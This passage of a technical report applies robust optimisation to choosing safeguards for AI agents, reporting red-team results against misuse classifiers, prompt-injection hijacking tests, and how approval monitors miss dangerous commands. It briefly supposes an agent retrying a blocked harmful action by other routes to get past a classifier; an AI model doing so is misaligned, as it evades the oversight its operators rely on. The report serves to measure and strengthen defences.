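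A firm can sometimes base a defensible ceiling on its losses on a contract that limits its liability, or on its total assets, since it cannot lose more than it has. But either ceiling leaves out further harm to clients and the public. A firm that wants to count that harm needs to estimate the largest total loss its agents could cause.

Chen, Berrett and colleagues (2026), in *Bulk-Calibrated Credal Ambiguity Sets*, propose a way to get the ceiling from data. They find a region, the "bulk", that contains all but a small share of the probability. The method allows arbitrary outcomes only inside the bulk, so the largest loss there becomes the ceiling, and a separate assumption limits the losses outside it. In tests on stock ordering with heavy-tailed demand, house-price prediction and online comment classification, they report better results on new data and shorter solution times than standard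 DRO methods.

The method is less useful for rare incidents. With m observations set aside to choose the bulk and 95% confidence, the smallest share of probability that it can leave outside is

√[ln(40) ÷ 2m]

This is about 4.3% for 1,000 observations, and reducing it to 1% takes about 18,000. The firm's incidents occur in about one in 100,000 tasks, so they could easily fall outside the bulk, where the result depends on the separate assumption.

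Chen and colleagues also relate contamination to two other sets. A contamination set adds probability to the worst outcomes. Trimming removes up to a share ε of the total probability, starting with the mildest outcomes, and rescales the rest. A total variation ball, which limits how much the probability of any event can differ from its nominal value, allows both changes. With an ε of 2% and a $200 million ceiling, the worst-case loss for the firm with no added safeguard is $5.96 million with contamination, $2.04 million with trimming and $6.00 million with the total variation ball. Trimming cannot account for unseen events, because removing some of the zeros from a record with no losses leaves only zeros.

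### Turning the worst case into a solvable problem

A ball usually contains infinitely many distributions, so the operator cannot check them one by one. Duality replaces this search with a much simpler one. For a Wasserstein ball, the idea is to drop the limit on how far probability can move and charge a price λ for each unit of distance instead. If P̂ gives equal weight to observed outcomes z₁, z₂ and so on, then

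worst-case expected loss = minimum over λ ≥ 0 of {λ × ε + average over i of [maximum over z of (ℓ(z) − λ × |z − zᵢ|)]}

For any λ ≥ 0, the expression in curly brackets is at least as large as the worst-case loss. Any distribution in the ball can be reached by moves whose total penalty is at most λ × ε, so adding λ × ε offsets the penalties. Under Guo's conditions, which include a loss that grows no faster than linearly, the λ that minimizes the expression makes it equal to the worst-case loss. The operator now has to find only λ and the worst place to move each observed outcome.

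The monitor's annual cost in millions of dollars is 0.5 + z, where z is the baseline number of incidents. If the price is below $1 million per incident, moving an outcome upwards always adds more to the loss than it costs, so the inner maximum is infinite. At $1 million or above, moving an outcome never adds more than it costs, so every outcome stays where it is. The lowest price that keeps the maximum finite is therefore $1 million, which gives a worst-case cost of 1.5 + ε, as before.

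The KL ball has a similar formula:

worst-case expected loss = minimum over λ > 0 of {λ × r + λ × ln(average under P̂ of e^(ℓ(z) ÷ λ))}

The average covers only outcomes that have some probability under P̂, so an unseen event cannot affect the result.

The firm can compare its four options by hand. Duality is more useful when an operator must choose continuous quantities, such as how much of its budget to spend on each of 20 safeguards. This problem combines a minimisation over budgets with a maximisation over distributions. For many common losses, duality turns it into a single minimisation that standard software can solve.

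### Setting the size by statistical coverage

The most common approach is to make the set large enough to have a 95% chance of containing the true distribution. The exact rate interval works this way. If the set contains the true distribution, the true expected loss of the chosen option cannot exceed its worst-case expected loss, so the worst-case figure is a 95% upper limit on the true one.

For a Wasserstein ball around observed data, theory gives a radius that shrinks as data accumulate, but the shrinking can be very slow when many quantities are uncertain. Reducing the radius tenfold takes about 100 times as much data with one or two uncertain quantities, and about ten billion times as much with ten. The formula also contains constants that depend on the tails of the true distribution, which the operator does not know. It applies only if those tails are extremely light, and even the Poisson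 distribution that the firm has assumed doesn't meet that condition.

The operator also doesn't need to cover the whole distribution. Schuurmans and Patrinos (2023), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization using Cost-Aware Ambiguity Sets*, restrict the set only in the direction that raises expected loss. They take a promising option, calculate an upper limit on its expected loss, and allow every distribution that keeps its expected loss within that limit. In their tests, the resulting choices were substantially less conservative than those of other DRO methods with the same guarantee.

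The benefit depends on how tight the upper limit is. One limit that they consider, from Hoeffding's inequality, adds a margin to the observed average:

margin = √[ln(20) ÷ 2n] × (largest loss − smallest loss)

For 1,000 tasks without an incident, and a smallest possible loss of zero, Hoeffding's margin is 3.9% of the largest possible loss. The exact limit is 0.3%, about 13 times lower. Schuurmans and Patrinos prefer another limit, which moves probability from the lowest observed losses to the largest possible loss. It is usually much tighter than Hoeffding's, but on a clean record it gives nearly the same 3.9%. The exact limit is lower because it uses the fact that each task either causes an incident or does not, while general-purpose limits such as the other two allow for losses of any size up to the largest possible.

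The firm could also set the radius by bootstrapping, which draws repeated samples from its record. Shen, Su and colleagues (2026), in *On Over-Conservatism under Low-Probability Extreme Events*, measure the distance between each sample and the original data and use the 95th percentile of these distances as the radius. With the firm's 12 months of data, the radius would be two incidents a year. The upper limit would then be three a year, well below the exact limit of 4.74, but the firm would still choose human approval. After a year with no incidents, every sample would also have none, so the radius would be zero.

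### Cross-validation and learned radii

Cross-validation sets the radius by how well the resulting choices perform on held-out data, instead of by coverage. The operator holds out part of its data, uses the rest to choose an option under each candidate radius, and calculates the loss from each chosen option on the held-out part. It repeats this with different parts held out and keeps the radius with the lowest average loss. Schuurmans and Patrinos note that such methods offer few rigorous guarantees for small samples.

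When incidents are rare, most held-out samples contain none. Suppose the firm uses cross-validation to choose the radius, holding out one month at a time. In 11 of the 12 rounds, the held-out month has no incident, so buying nothing is cheapest in hindsight. In the other round, the held-out month has the year's only incident, and the 11 months used for estimation have none. Across the 12 rounds, a radius between about 0.50 and 0.57 incidents a year gives the lowest cost and leads the firm to buy the monitor. The monitor was already the cheapest option at the firm's best estimate, so cross-validation has added no protection. After a year with no incidents, any radius small enough that the firm buys nothing would score best.

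Guo examines whether a model trained on other problems can predict the right radius from features such as sample size and volatility. Guo compares the model's predictions with the distances needed in a separate group of problems, and adds a margin that would have been large enough in about 95% of them. This procedure, called split conformal calibration, guarantees 95% coverage if the new problem is exchangeable with the calibration problems, which roughly means that it could just as well have been one of them.

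A 95% guarantee requires at least 19 calibration problems, so the firm would need at least 19 comparable operators whose true incident rates it somehow knew. It could simulate the operators instead, but the radius would then depend on the incident rates it assumed.

Better coverage also did not lead to better decisions in Guo's experiments. In 25,000 simulated stock-ordering problems, the calibrated sets contained the true distribution 95.5% of the time, and sets with a bootstrap radius did so 91.1% of the time. But average regret, the extra cost compared with the best possible decision, was 1.22 for the calibrated sets and 0.68 for the bootstrap sets. The radius could not have caused this difference, because the slope was the same for every order size, so a larger radius added the same amount to the cost of each. The calibrated sets did worse because they were centred on a fitted model instead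 of the observed data. The firm's options have different slopes, so its choice does depend on the radius.

In simulated investment portfolios, the sets with a bootstrap radius contained the true distribution 0% of the time. But their decisions were about as good as those from the calibrated sets, and their worst-case losses were always valid upper limits on the loss of the chosen portfolio. Guo used an approximate measure of distance, and many of the calculations did not fully converge, so the 0% figure is uncertain. The result still fits the theory, which only requires a set to give a valid upper limit on the loss of the chosen option.

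Calibrated radii can also fail when the model is wrong or conditions change. When Guo deliberately used the wrong kind of model, coverage fell to 19.4%. In a separate sequence of 1,500 observations with changing conditions, a fixed calibrated radius gave 59.3% coverage, while one that adjusted after each error gave 94.9%. That adjustment requires frequent feedback, which an operator with one incident a year does not get.

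### When the set makes rare events too likely

Shen and colleagues argue that Wasserstein balls can lead planners to overspend on rare events. In their simplest example, a planner must decide how much generating capacity to add before knowing electricity demand. Demand can be 1, 1.5, 2 or, in an extreme event with a 1% probability, 4. Moving probability from 2 to 4 covers a distance of 2, so a radius of 0.15 allows 7.5 percentage points of probability to move. This shift raises the probability of the extreme event from 1% to 8.5% and the best amount of new capacity from 0.5 to 1.5, the most the example allows.

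They propose a combined measure of distance:

(1 − β) × Wasserstein distance + β × KL(Q‖P̂)

The KL term penalises large relative increases in probability, such as a rise from 1% to 8.5%. With β at 0.97 and the same radius, the worst-case probability of the extreme event is 4.79%.

Whether 8.5% is too high depends on how many observations the 1% is based on, which the example does not specify. If the planner had seen one extreme event in 100 observations, the exact 95% upper limit would be about 4.7%, very close to the figure from the combined measure. With ten in 1,000, the limit would be about 1.7%, and both sets would be too conservative.

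Shen and colleagues also tested the method on a small model of a power grid, using ten years of wind, solar and demand data. Extreme days made up 2.2% of the training data. Their worst-case probability was 15.0% with the Wasserstein ball and 7.5% with the combined measure. The combined measure also halved the energy storage in the plan, from 55.5 to 27.7 megawatt-hours. On days held back for testing, the new plan cost 8.5% less in normal conditions, and unmet demand on extreme days was almost the same, at 165 megawatt-hours a day compared with 166. On a larger grid, the Wasserstein ball multiplied the probability of the extreme event by 22 and the combined measure by 4.5, but solving the problem with the combined measure took an hour instead of 22 minutes.

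This is good evidence that the Wasserstein ball was too large for those grids, where extreme days were uncommon but present in the data. The combined measure would not suit an operator with no recorded incidents, because it would assign zero probability to an incident that had never happened. Shen and colleagues prove that their set contains only scenarios already in the nominal distribution, since the KL term is infinite for any other.

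Caunhye and Alem (2021), in *Robust Stochastic Optimization with Rare-Event Modeling*, treat rare and ordinary events separately. They put a divergence ball around the probabilities of ordinary events and use a Poisson model to limit the probability of rare ones. They tested this on disaster relief planning in Brazil, using 18 years of flood and landslide data. They report better and more stable average performance than with Wasserstein, moment or general divergence sets, which led to plans that prepared too heavily for rare disasters.

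Their formula would not work for the firm. It requires at least one rare event on record, and if there is exactly one, its main assumption holds only when there is at most one ordinary scenario. It also sets the total probability of the rare scenarios equal to the Poisson probability of seeing exactly the same number of rare events again, which is not the chance that the next event will be rare. But separating rare events from ordinary ones is still useful. An operator with many small losses and one large one could put a ball around the distribution of small losses and use an exact rate interval and a ceiling for the large ones.

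The firm knows its number of incidents and its exposure, and it assumes a fixed cost per incident. A rate interval uses all of this information. The other sets are useful when an operator has different evidence.

| Evidence | Suitable set | What the operator must still supply |
|---|---|---|
| A count of incidents and the exposure, with similar costs per incident | Rate interval | A confidence level and a reason to treat incidents as independent |
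| Reliable outside figures for the mean or variance of losses | Moment set | A margin of error for those figures |
| A large record that includes every outcome that matters | Ball KL(Q‖P̂) ≤ r | A radius |
| Few or no incidents, with a known list of possible outcomes | Ball KL(P̂‖Q) ≤ r | A radius checked against the exact limit, and the largest possible loss |
| Losses on a common scale, where unseen losses may lie beyond the observed ones | Wasserstein ball | A radius, which a clean record cannot provide |
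| A good record that may not apply to a small share of cases | Contamination set | The size of that share and a loss ceiling |
| Many ordinary losses and very few severe ones | A ball for ordinary losses and a rate interval for severe ones | A radius for the ball and a ceiling for severe losses |

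## Measuring what a safeguard does to the incident rate

The firm put its safeguard factors at 0.5 for the monitor and 0.2 for human approval. Each factor is the incident rate with the safeguard divided by the rate without it, and nobody can observe both rates for the same work at the same time. Comparing incident counts from before and after buying the safeguard is often a misleading substitute.

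### Before-and-after counts

Suppose the firm buys the monitor after a year with one incident and has none in its second year. Even if the monitor did nothing and the rate stayed at one a year, the firm would have a 37% chance of a second year without incidents. One incident followed by none is compatible with the monitor multiplying the rate by any factor up to 19. If the two years have equal exposure, the chance that a single incident falls in the first is 1 ÷ (1 + factor), which drops to 5% only when the factor reaches 19. To show with 95% confidence that the factor is below 0.8, the firm would need a second year without incidents after at least six in the first.

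If firms buy a safeguard because they had an incident, comparing their incident rates before and after the purchase also overstates its effect. Among many firms that each have a true rate of one incident a year, those with at least one incident in the first year average 1.58 that year, because firms with none are excluded. The same group averages 1 in the second year. If these firms all bought a monitor that does nothing at the end of the first year, it would appear to multiply their incident rate by 0.63.

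A monitor that makes incidents easier to detect can also hide its own benefit, as in this example with equal exposure in both periods.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| True incidents | 10 | 6 |
| Chance of detection | 50% | 90% |
| Recorded incidents | 5 | 5.4 |

The true factor is 0.6, but the recorded counts give 1.08, as if the monitor had made things slightly worse. Dividing each count by its chance of detection corrects the error:

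(5.4 ÷ 0.9) ÷ (5 ÷ 0.5) = 0.6

An operator rarely knows its detection rates this well. If the detection rate was between 30% and 70% before the purchase and between 80% and 100% after it, the factor could be from 0.32 to 0.95.

Mengesha and colleagues argue that reporting bias distorts trends less than totals, as long as the bias is stable. Switching on a monitor changes the bias. The firm can measure that change by planting harmless imitation incidents before and after it switches the monitor on, and counting how many its staff or systems report each time.

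### Blocked actions with unknown outcomes

Blocking creates a different problem. When a monitor stops an action, nobody learns whether the action would have caused harm. Suppose the monitor blocks 200 actions in a year and one incident gets through. The factor is then

incidents that got through ÷ (incidents that got through + incidents prevented)

The factor is about 0.005 if all 200 blocked actions would have caused incidents, 0.5 if only one would have, and 1 if none would have, but the log of blocked actions is the same in all three cases.

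Statisticians call this the selective labels problem, in which a decision determines which outcomes anyone sees. For example, a judge learns whether a defendant reoffends on bail only if the defendant gets bail. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) describes a medical version, in which doctors predict recovery after cardiac arrest. The same judgments that a prediction model is supposed to support can affect whether a patient's recovery is observed, and for some patients it never is.

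The allowed actions are a poor guide to the blocked ones, because the monitor blocks the actions that look most dangerous. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) considers the further difficulty that the decision-maker may have seen information missing from the records. To get a single estimate instead of a range, it assumes that cases with the same recorded features would have turned out alike whether or not their outcomes were observed, and that every kind of case has some chance of having its outcome observed. A human reviewer may break the first assumption by acting on a hunch that isn't logged, and a monitor that blocks everything above a fixed risk score breaks the second.

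*Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) applies worst-case reasoning to the problem. Its example is a lender that repeatedly retrains its credit model while its decisions change applicants' finances. The lender sees repayment only for the applicants it accepts, and retraining on them alone can produce a model very far from the one full data would give. The robust method uses the observed outcomes of accepted applicants, sets a range for each rejected applicant's chance of repaying, and trains the model to minimize an upper bound on the expected loss within those ranges.

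To narrow the ranges, the method assumes a limit on how much the chance of repaying can differ between similar applicants. The firm could do the same. Suppose its monitor gives each action a risk score, and the one incident came from 500 allowed actions that scored just below the blocking threshold, a harm rate of 0.2%. Suppose also that the 200 blocked actions scored ten points higher, and that the chance of harm changes by at most 0.05 percentage points per point of score. The blocked actions' chance of harm is then at most 0.7%, so the monitor prevented between 0 and 1.4 incidents, and its factor is between 0.42 and 1. This treats the 0.2% as exact, although a rate based on one incident is very uncertain.

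In a lending simulation with 100,000 applicants in each of 400 rounds, the average width of the ranges fell to about 8 percentage points, and the robust model performed nearly as well as one trained on every outcome. But the lender cannot use accepted cases alone to learn the limit on differences between similar applicants. Valdrighi and colleagues suggest using expert judgment or accepting some applicants at random. With 2,000 random acceptances, their estimate of the limit averaged 0.29, while the true value was 0.15. Overestimating the limit widens the ranges, which is safer than making them too narrow. A lender can afford 2,000 experiments of this kind, but they would be too expensive for a firm whose failures cost $2 million each.

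*Hidden Tails* (Mansouri, 2026) instead assumes that the odds of a bad outcome in hidden cases differ from those in similar observed cases by at most a chosen factor. With a factor of 10 and the same 0.2% harm rate, the 200 blocked actions would have caused between 0.04 and 3.9 incidents, which gives a safeguard factor between 0.20 and 0.96. The assumption fails when the observed harm rate is zero, because ten times zero odds is still zero, and an operator with no observed harm would have to conclude that its monitor had prevented nothing.

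### Evidence on misuse classifiers

Direct tests avoid some of these problems by giving the safeguard cases already known to be dangerous. The most detailed published results concern misuse classifiers, which are models that screen requests and answers for dangerous content. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) used a random sample of prompts from red-teamers, people who attack a system to find its weaknesses. About 14% of the attacks succeeded against a model with ordinary safety training. Adding a classifier for requests reduced this to 2%, and another for answers reduced it to 0.5%. Compared with safety training alone, the two classifiers together had a factor of about 0.04 on these prompts. Anthropic, which developed the classifiers, reports that they also increased the computing required by 23.7% and refusals of harmless queries by 0.38%.

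*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) tested a system from the same company that needs less compute. In about 1,700 hours and 198,000 attempts, red-teamers found one high-risk vulnerability, meaning an attack that drew sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of eight dangerous questions. Testing of an older design found 13 in 695,000 attempts. The discovery rate per attempt was 73% lower for the newer system, but the counts are small. If the two systems were equally vulnerable and attempts were independent, a split of the 14 vulnerabilities at least this favourable to the newer system would still occur about 15% of the time.

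The evidence on computing power and flagging rates is much stronger. The new system's classifiers used 3.5% as much computing power as those of the older design. In a month-long trial on real traffic, the new system flagged 0.05% of queries. The published figure for the original classifiers was 0.38%, but in the paper's own comparison the older design flagged only 0.073%, so the new system accounts for little of the drop from 0.38% to 0.05%.

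None of these figures is a safeguard factor for real misuse, because real attackers have a different mix of skill and persistence, and a dangerous answer does not always lead to harm. Government bodies could check developers' own tests. The UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation both red-teamed versions of the system, but the vulnerability counts come from Anthropic's own program. A government tester would need to run the same attacks with the safeguard on and off, and publish both success rates, to estimate a safeguard factor independently.

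### Evidence on approving agents' actions

The firm's options B and C are closer to the controls on coding agents. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can ask a person to approve risky commands or use "auto mode", in which a classifier decides whether to allow them. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) compares the two in an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through each session, the experimenters replaced one routine approval request with a request to run a clearly dangerous command, which would not run even if the tester approved it. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives earlier results for the classifier alone, and Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* reports a separate stress test.

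| Who or what decided | Test cases | Share that got through |
|---|---|---|
| Paid testers | One dangerous command in each of 1,053 sessions | 86.4% |
| Classifier | The same commands | 11.0% |
| Classifier, earlier results | 52 real dangerous actions by agents at Anthropic | 17% |
| Classifier, earlier results | 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data | 5.7% |
| Classifier, separate stress test | 128 ambiguous scenarios | 81% |

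If all of these actions would have caused incidents, the testers' safeguard factor would be the share that got through, 0.86. That is far worse than the 0.1 to 0.4 the firm assumes for human approval. At 0.86 and a baseline rate of one incident a year, human approval would cost the firm $3.2 million a year, compared with $2.0 million for doing nothing.

The firm's reviewers may well do better, because they would see only risky actions, while the testers saw mostly routine ones and had no real project to protect. Attention also seems to depend on the kind of request, since users of Claude Code reject 39% of the plans it proposes but only 3% of its requests for permission. Still, the firm should test its reviewers before assuming that they catch 80% of dangerous actions.

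The classifier's results range from 5.7% to 81%, so there is no single factor that an operator could copy. The figure for real actions is the most relevant to the firm, but with only 52 cases, its 90% interval runs from about 9% to 28%. The sample also contains only actions that an employee refused or that someone flagged later, so it leaves out actions that nobody noticed.

The factor also depends on how the operator sets the classifier. The classifier's first stage missed 6.6% of the real dangerous actions but blocked 8.5% of 10,000 ordinary ones. Adding a second stage reduced these false blocks to 0.4% but raised the misses to 17%. An operator that loosens its classifier after staff complaints therefore needs to estimate the factor again.

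Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of flagged sessions with human approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. The ratio, 0.38, is weak evidence of the classifier's effect because users chose their own mode, perhaps based on the task. The percentages also cover only flagged sessions, so if the safety systems flagged more harmless sessions in one mode than in the other, that mode's percentage would be lower as a result.

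A test that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs comes closer to a direct estimate. It made 720 attempts to hijack each agent with hidden instructions. Against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, 19.03% of attempts succeeded with full access and 5.83% with an automated reviewer, so the reviewer multiplied the success rate by 0.31. Against Claude's newest models, no attempts succeeded in auto mode, but only 0.09% succeeded without safeguards. That rate is too low for the test to estimate auto mode's factor, because zero successes in 720 attempts gives an upper limit of 0.42%, which is higher than the rate without safeguards.

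### Why a tested factor may not hold

A tested factor applies to a particular safeguard facing a particular set of cases, and both can change. Attackers look for new methods. Cunningham and colleagues report that no one in their bounty program found a single attack on an intermediate version of their system that drew answers to all the dangerous questions in as much detail as an unprotected model would give. Experts outside the program did find what they call universal jailbreaks, with substantial effort. Defenders also improve their safeguards. Anthropic strengthened the auto mode classifier after Apollo Research, a safety company, tested it, and the classifier's miss rate on Apollo's attacks fell from 12% to 7%. An operator facing deliberate misuse should therefore expect its factor to drift, and a year-old test may be a poor guide to the current value.

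Agents can also get past a safeguard without any attacker. When the classifier blocks an action, Claude usually finds a safer approach or asks the user. But if an agent kept trying to do the same harmful thing in different ways, and each attempt had an independent 17% chance of getting through, the chance that at least one of three attempts succeeded would be 43%. Claude Code limits this risk by returning to human approval after three blocks in a row.

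People adapt as well, and some avoid a safeguard that slows them down. Anthropic found that 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission checks bypassed. If a quarter of the firm's work escaped human approval in this way, and the rest had a factor of 0.2, the overall factor would be

0.25 + 0.75 × 0.2 = 0.4

Staff may also take more risk because they trust the safeguard. If they responded to the monitor by giving agents tasks twice as dangerous, a factor of 0.5 would leave the number of incidents unchanged. If the tasks were three times as dangerous, incidents would rise by half.

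Reviewers who see many harmless requests start approving requests by habit. In the experiment with paid testers, people blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. A short trial with fresh reviewers would therefore make human approval look more effective than it is.

Safeguards can miss the same dangerous actions, which reduces the benefit of combining them. Suppose an operator runs two filters and each misses 10% of dangerous actions. If their errors are independent, 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of dangerous actions get past both. If they miss exactly the same actions, 10% get past both and the second filter adds nothing. Now suppose each filter still misses 10% overall, but 5% of dangerous actions look harmless to both. If their errors on the rest are independent, about 5.3% get past both, more than five times the rate with fully independent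 errors.

Two safeguards can miss the same attacks for a shared reason, which reliability engineers call common-cause failure. Two filters may have learned from the same data, or a reviewer may rely on the same misleading description that fooled the monitor. In the paid testers' results, people blocked 13.6% of all the dangerous commands, but only 6 of the 116 that the classifier missed, or about 5%. Requiring both the person and the classifier to approve would have let through 110 dangerous commands, compared with about 100 if their errors had been independent. Cunningham and colleagues found that errors were less correlated between a separate classifier and a detector reading the model's internal activity than between two separate classifiers, and that combining the two different kinds gave better protection.

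If the firm bought both the monitor and human approval, their combined factor would be 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1, assuming their errors are independent. It could be as high as 0.2 if the monitor also misses every action that reviewers miss.

### Designs that isolate the effect

An operator can learn more about a safeguard if it plans the comparison before switching the safeguard on.

| Design | What the operator does | What it estimates | Main weakness |
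|---|---|---|---|
| Staggered rollout | Switches the safeguard on for different clients at different times, in random order | The overall effect, including changes in behaviour | Needs many incidents |
| Randomised thresholds | Varies at random the risk score at which the safeguard blocks an action | The harm that borderline blocks prevent | Lets some dangerous actions run |
| Shadow mode | Runs the safeguard without letting it block anything | False alarms, and which incidents it would have flagged | Gives no protection and misses changes in behaviour |
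| Audit of blocked cases | Asks experts to judge blocked actions, or reruns them in an isolated copy of the system | How much harm the blocks prevented | Relies on judgment or on a realistic copy |
| Planted cases | Inserts harmless imitations of dangerous actions | The share that the safeguard misses | The imitations may be easier or harder to spot than real cases |

A staggered rollout is the most convincing design, because a new model or a busy season affects clients both with and without the safeguard. It is also far too slow for the firm. If half of the firm's work had a monitor that halves the incident rate, the firm would need about 54 incidents, or about 70 years, to have an 80% chance of showing that the monitor has any effect. The firm could count near misses instead, if it had good reason to think that the monitor reduces them in the same proportion as incidents. It would also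 need to detect near misses equally well in both groups, for instance by checking every client's data against backups.

Randomised thresholds have the same problem with rare harm. If the monitor blocked 200 actions a year and 0.5% of them would have caused incidents, letting through a random tenth would produce one incident every ten years on average. The firm would put its clients at risk and learn almost nothing. Experimenting with easily reversed actions would be safer, but the results might not apply to deletions that are hard to reverse.

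Shadow mode quickly shows how many false alarms to expect, and Cunningham and colleagues used it for their month-long trial. Measuring how many incidents the monitor misses takes longer because incidents are rare. The firm could get some of the same information by running the monitor on its first-year logs to see whether it would have flagged the one incident and any near misses.

Audits work best when the operator chooses the cases carefully. Mansouri ranks hidden cases by how much their outcomes could change the estimated risk, divided by the cost of checking them. In an experiment with loans whose outcomes he had hidden, revealing about 16% of the outcomes by this ranking removed a median of 61% of the ambiguity, compared with 16% when he chose cases at random. The loan outcomes already existed, but a blocked deletion has no outcome to recover, so even an audit of all 200 blocked actions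 would give only an informed opinion about what they would have done.

### Stating the factor as a range

Planted cases are the firm's most practical starting point. Suppose it plants 20 dangerous actions for the monitor, which misses 10, and 50 for its reviewers, who also miss 10. The best estimates of the miss rates are then 0.5 and 0.2, as the firm assumed, and the exact binomial method gives a 90% interval for each.

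The test can only cover what happens when an action reaches the safeguard, so the firm raises the upper limits to allow for problems in use. It assumes that up to 10% of its agents' work might escape each safeguard, and that agents might get past up to a quarter of the monitor's blocks by trying another route. The second assumption does not apply to human reviewers, because they end the task when they reject an action.

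| | Monitor | Human approval |
|---|---|---|
| Planted actions missed | 10 of 20 | 10 of 50 |
| 90% interval from the test | 0.30 to 0.70 | 0.11 to 0.32 |
| Upper limit if 10% of work escapes | 0.73 | 0.39 |
| Upper limit if agents also get past a quarter of blocks | 0.80 | 0.39 |
| Range to use | 0.3 to 0.8 | 0.1 to 0.4 |

Planting more cases would narrow the interval from the test but not the allowances, which are judgments. The firm can check its allowance for work that escapes review by counting the risky actions that ran without review. It can check its allowance for failed blocks by searching the logs for blocked actions that later succeeded in another form. If more work escapes or more blocks fail than it allowed for, it should raise the upper limits. It should not automatically cap them at 1, because a safeguard can leave the firm with more incidents than before if it encourages staff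 to take enough extra risk.

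## Solving the worst-case problem when the safeguard changes the rate

The firm now has ranges for the baseline rate (0.05 to 4.74 incidents a year) and for the safeguard factors (0.3 to 0.8 for the monitor and 0.1 to 0.4 for human approval). Because each safeguard changes how many incidents happen, the ambiguity set is decision-dependent: each option x has its own set, 𝒫(x). The firm solves

minimise over x: the maximum over P in 𝒫(x) of E_P[ℓ(x, Z)]

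Z is the number of incidents with option x in place. If incidents arrive independently and a safeguard stops each one with the same probability, Z follows a Poisson distribution whose mean is the baseline rate times the safeguard factor.

### The firm's answer in two steps

For each option, the worst distribution is the one with the highest mean. The firm can first set the rate at its upper limit of 4.74 and keep the safeguard factors at their best estimates. It can then also raise the factors to the top of their ranges.

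| Option | Plausible mean (incidents a year) | Worst-case cost with factors at best estimates ($ million) | Worst-case cost with factors at the top of their ranges ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: nothing more | 0.05 to 4.74 | 9.49 | 9.49 |
| B: automated monitor | 0.015 to 3.80 | 5.24 | 8.09 |
| C: human approval | 0.005 to 1.90 | 3.40 | 5.30 |
| D: suspend the feature | 0 | 4.00 | 4.00 |

Human approval has the lowest worst-case expected loss in the first step, but suspension has the lowest in the second. The rate limit is the same in both steps, so the switch comes entirely from uncertainty about the safeguards. That uncertainty leads to suspension only because the firm is also unsure of its baseline rate. If the firm were sure the rate was one incident a year, the same uncertainty about the safeguards would lead it to buy none of them.

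| Baseline rate | Factors at best estimates | Factors at the top of their ranges |
|---|---|---|
| 1 a year (best estimate) | Monitor, $1.5 million | Nothing more, $2.0 million |
| 4.74 a year (upper limit) | Human approval, $3.4 million | Suspension, $4.0 million |

Uncertainty about a safeguard's effect makes it less worth buying, and the best alternative depends on the incident rate. With both factors at the top of their ranges, buying nothing is cheapest below 1.25 incidents a year, human approval is cheapest between 1.25 and about 3.1, and suspension is cheapest above that. The monitor is never cheaper than all the others.

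At the upper limit of the rate, human approval costs less than suspension only if its factor is below about 0.26. More testing alone would not bring the factor that low. Even if a huge test showed that reviewers miss exactly 20% of dangerous actions, the allowance for 10% of work escaping review would bring the factor to 0.28. The firm would first have to reduce the share of work that escapes review. If it could justify an allowance of 3%, and reviewers missed a fifth of the planted dangerous actions, it would still need to plant more than 300 of them instead of 50.

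The firm can still compare its four options by hand. It could also use a single fixed set of every plausible combination of baseline rate and safeguard factors and get the same answer. Continuous choices, such as how to divide a budget, need harder methods.

### Sets that move with the decision

Researchers make an ambiguity set depend on a decision by moving its centre, changing its radius, or both. Rahimian and Mehrotra (2026), in *On the Relevance of Incorporating Decision Dependence in Distributional Ambiguity*, move the centre of a moment set. Their nominal mean is

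μ₀(x) = μ̄ × (1 + u₁x₁ + u₂x₂ + …)

where μ̄ is the mean with no measures in place, xᵢ is the level of measure i, and uᵢ is the proportional effect of one unit of it. The set contains every distribution whose mean is within a chosen percentage of μ₀(x), with similar limits on the second moment, which reflects the spread.

This formula would suit the firm badly because it adds the safeguards' effects. With a baseline mean of 1, the monitor's effect is −0.5 and human approval's is −0.8, so buying both would give an impossible mean of −0.3 incidents a year. Safeguard factors multiply, so the mean should be 0.1 if the two safeguards' errors are independent. A single percentage for every option would not work either, because the upper limit on the mean is 4.74 times the best estimate with no safeguard, 7.6 times with the monitor and 9.5 times with human approval.

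The centre can also come from data. Qu, Jia and You (2025), in *Decision-Dependent Distributionally Robust Optimization with Application to Dynamic Pricing*, build Wasserstein-type sets from observations made at several past decisions. The radius that guarantees coverage depends on the number of observations at each past decision and on how far an untried decision can be from the nearest tried one. This makes sense for prices, because demand at $10 is informative about demand at $11. But the firm has tried only option A, and it can't learn from a year without safeguards how many dangerous actions a reviewer would catch.

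*Decision-dependent distributionally robust standard quadratic optimization with Wasserstein ambiguity* (2026) keeps the centre of the Wasserstein ball at the observed data and lets the radius depend on the decision. The firm's example shows why the radius may need to vary. Suppose the firm centred a ball on its best estimate for each option but used the same radius, 3.74 incidents a year, for all of them. The worst-case costs would be $9.5 million for doing nothing, $9.0 million for the monitor, $9.4 million for human approval and $11.5 million for suspension. The firm would buy the monitor, because the ball around suspension would include distributions in which a switched-off feature causes 3.74 incidents a year.

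### Why the problem often stops being convex

A minimisation problem is convex if any blend of two allowed decisions is also allowed, and its loss is no greater than the same blend of their losses. Software can then reliably find the best decision by making small improvements. Many standard distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) problems are convex, but decision-dependent versions often are not.

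The dual formula for a Wasserstein ball shows one reason. It contains the term

price per unit of distance × radius

and the software chooses the price. If the radius is fixed, this term is a straight line in the price. If the radius depends on the decision, the software chooses both numbers and the term is a product of two unknowns, which is generally not convex. Rahimian and Mehrotra's dual problem has the same kind of product, between the prices and the decision-dependent limits on the moments.

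A small budget problem shows the consequence. Suppose a firm splits a fixed budget between prevention, which can stop up to 80% of incidents, and damage limitation, which can remove up to 60% of the cost of each incident. If it spends a share t on prevention and each effect is proportional to spending, the fraction of the expected loss that remains is

(1 − 0.8t) × (0.4 + 0.6t)

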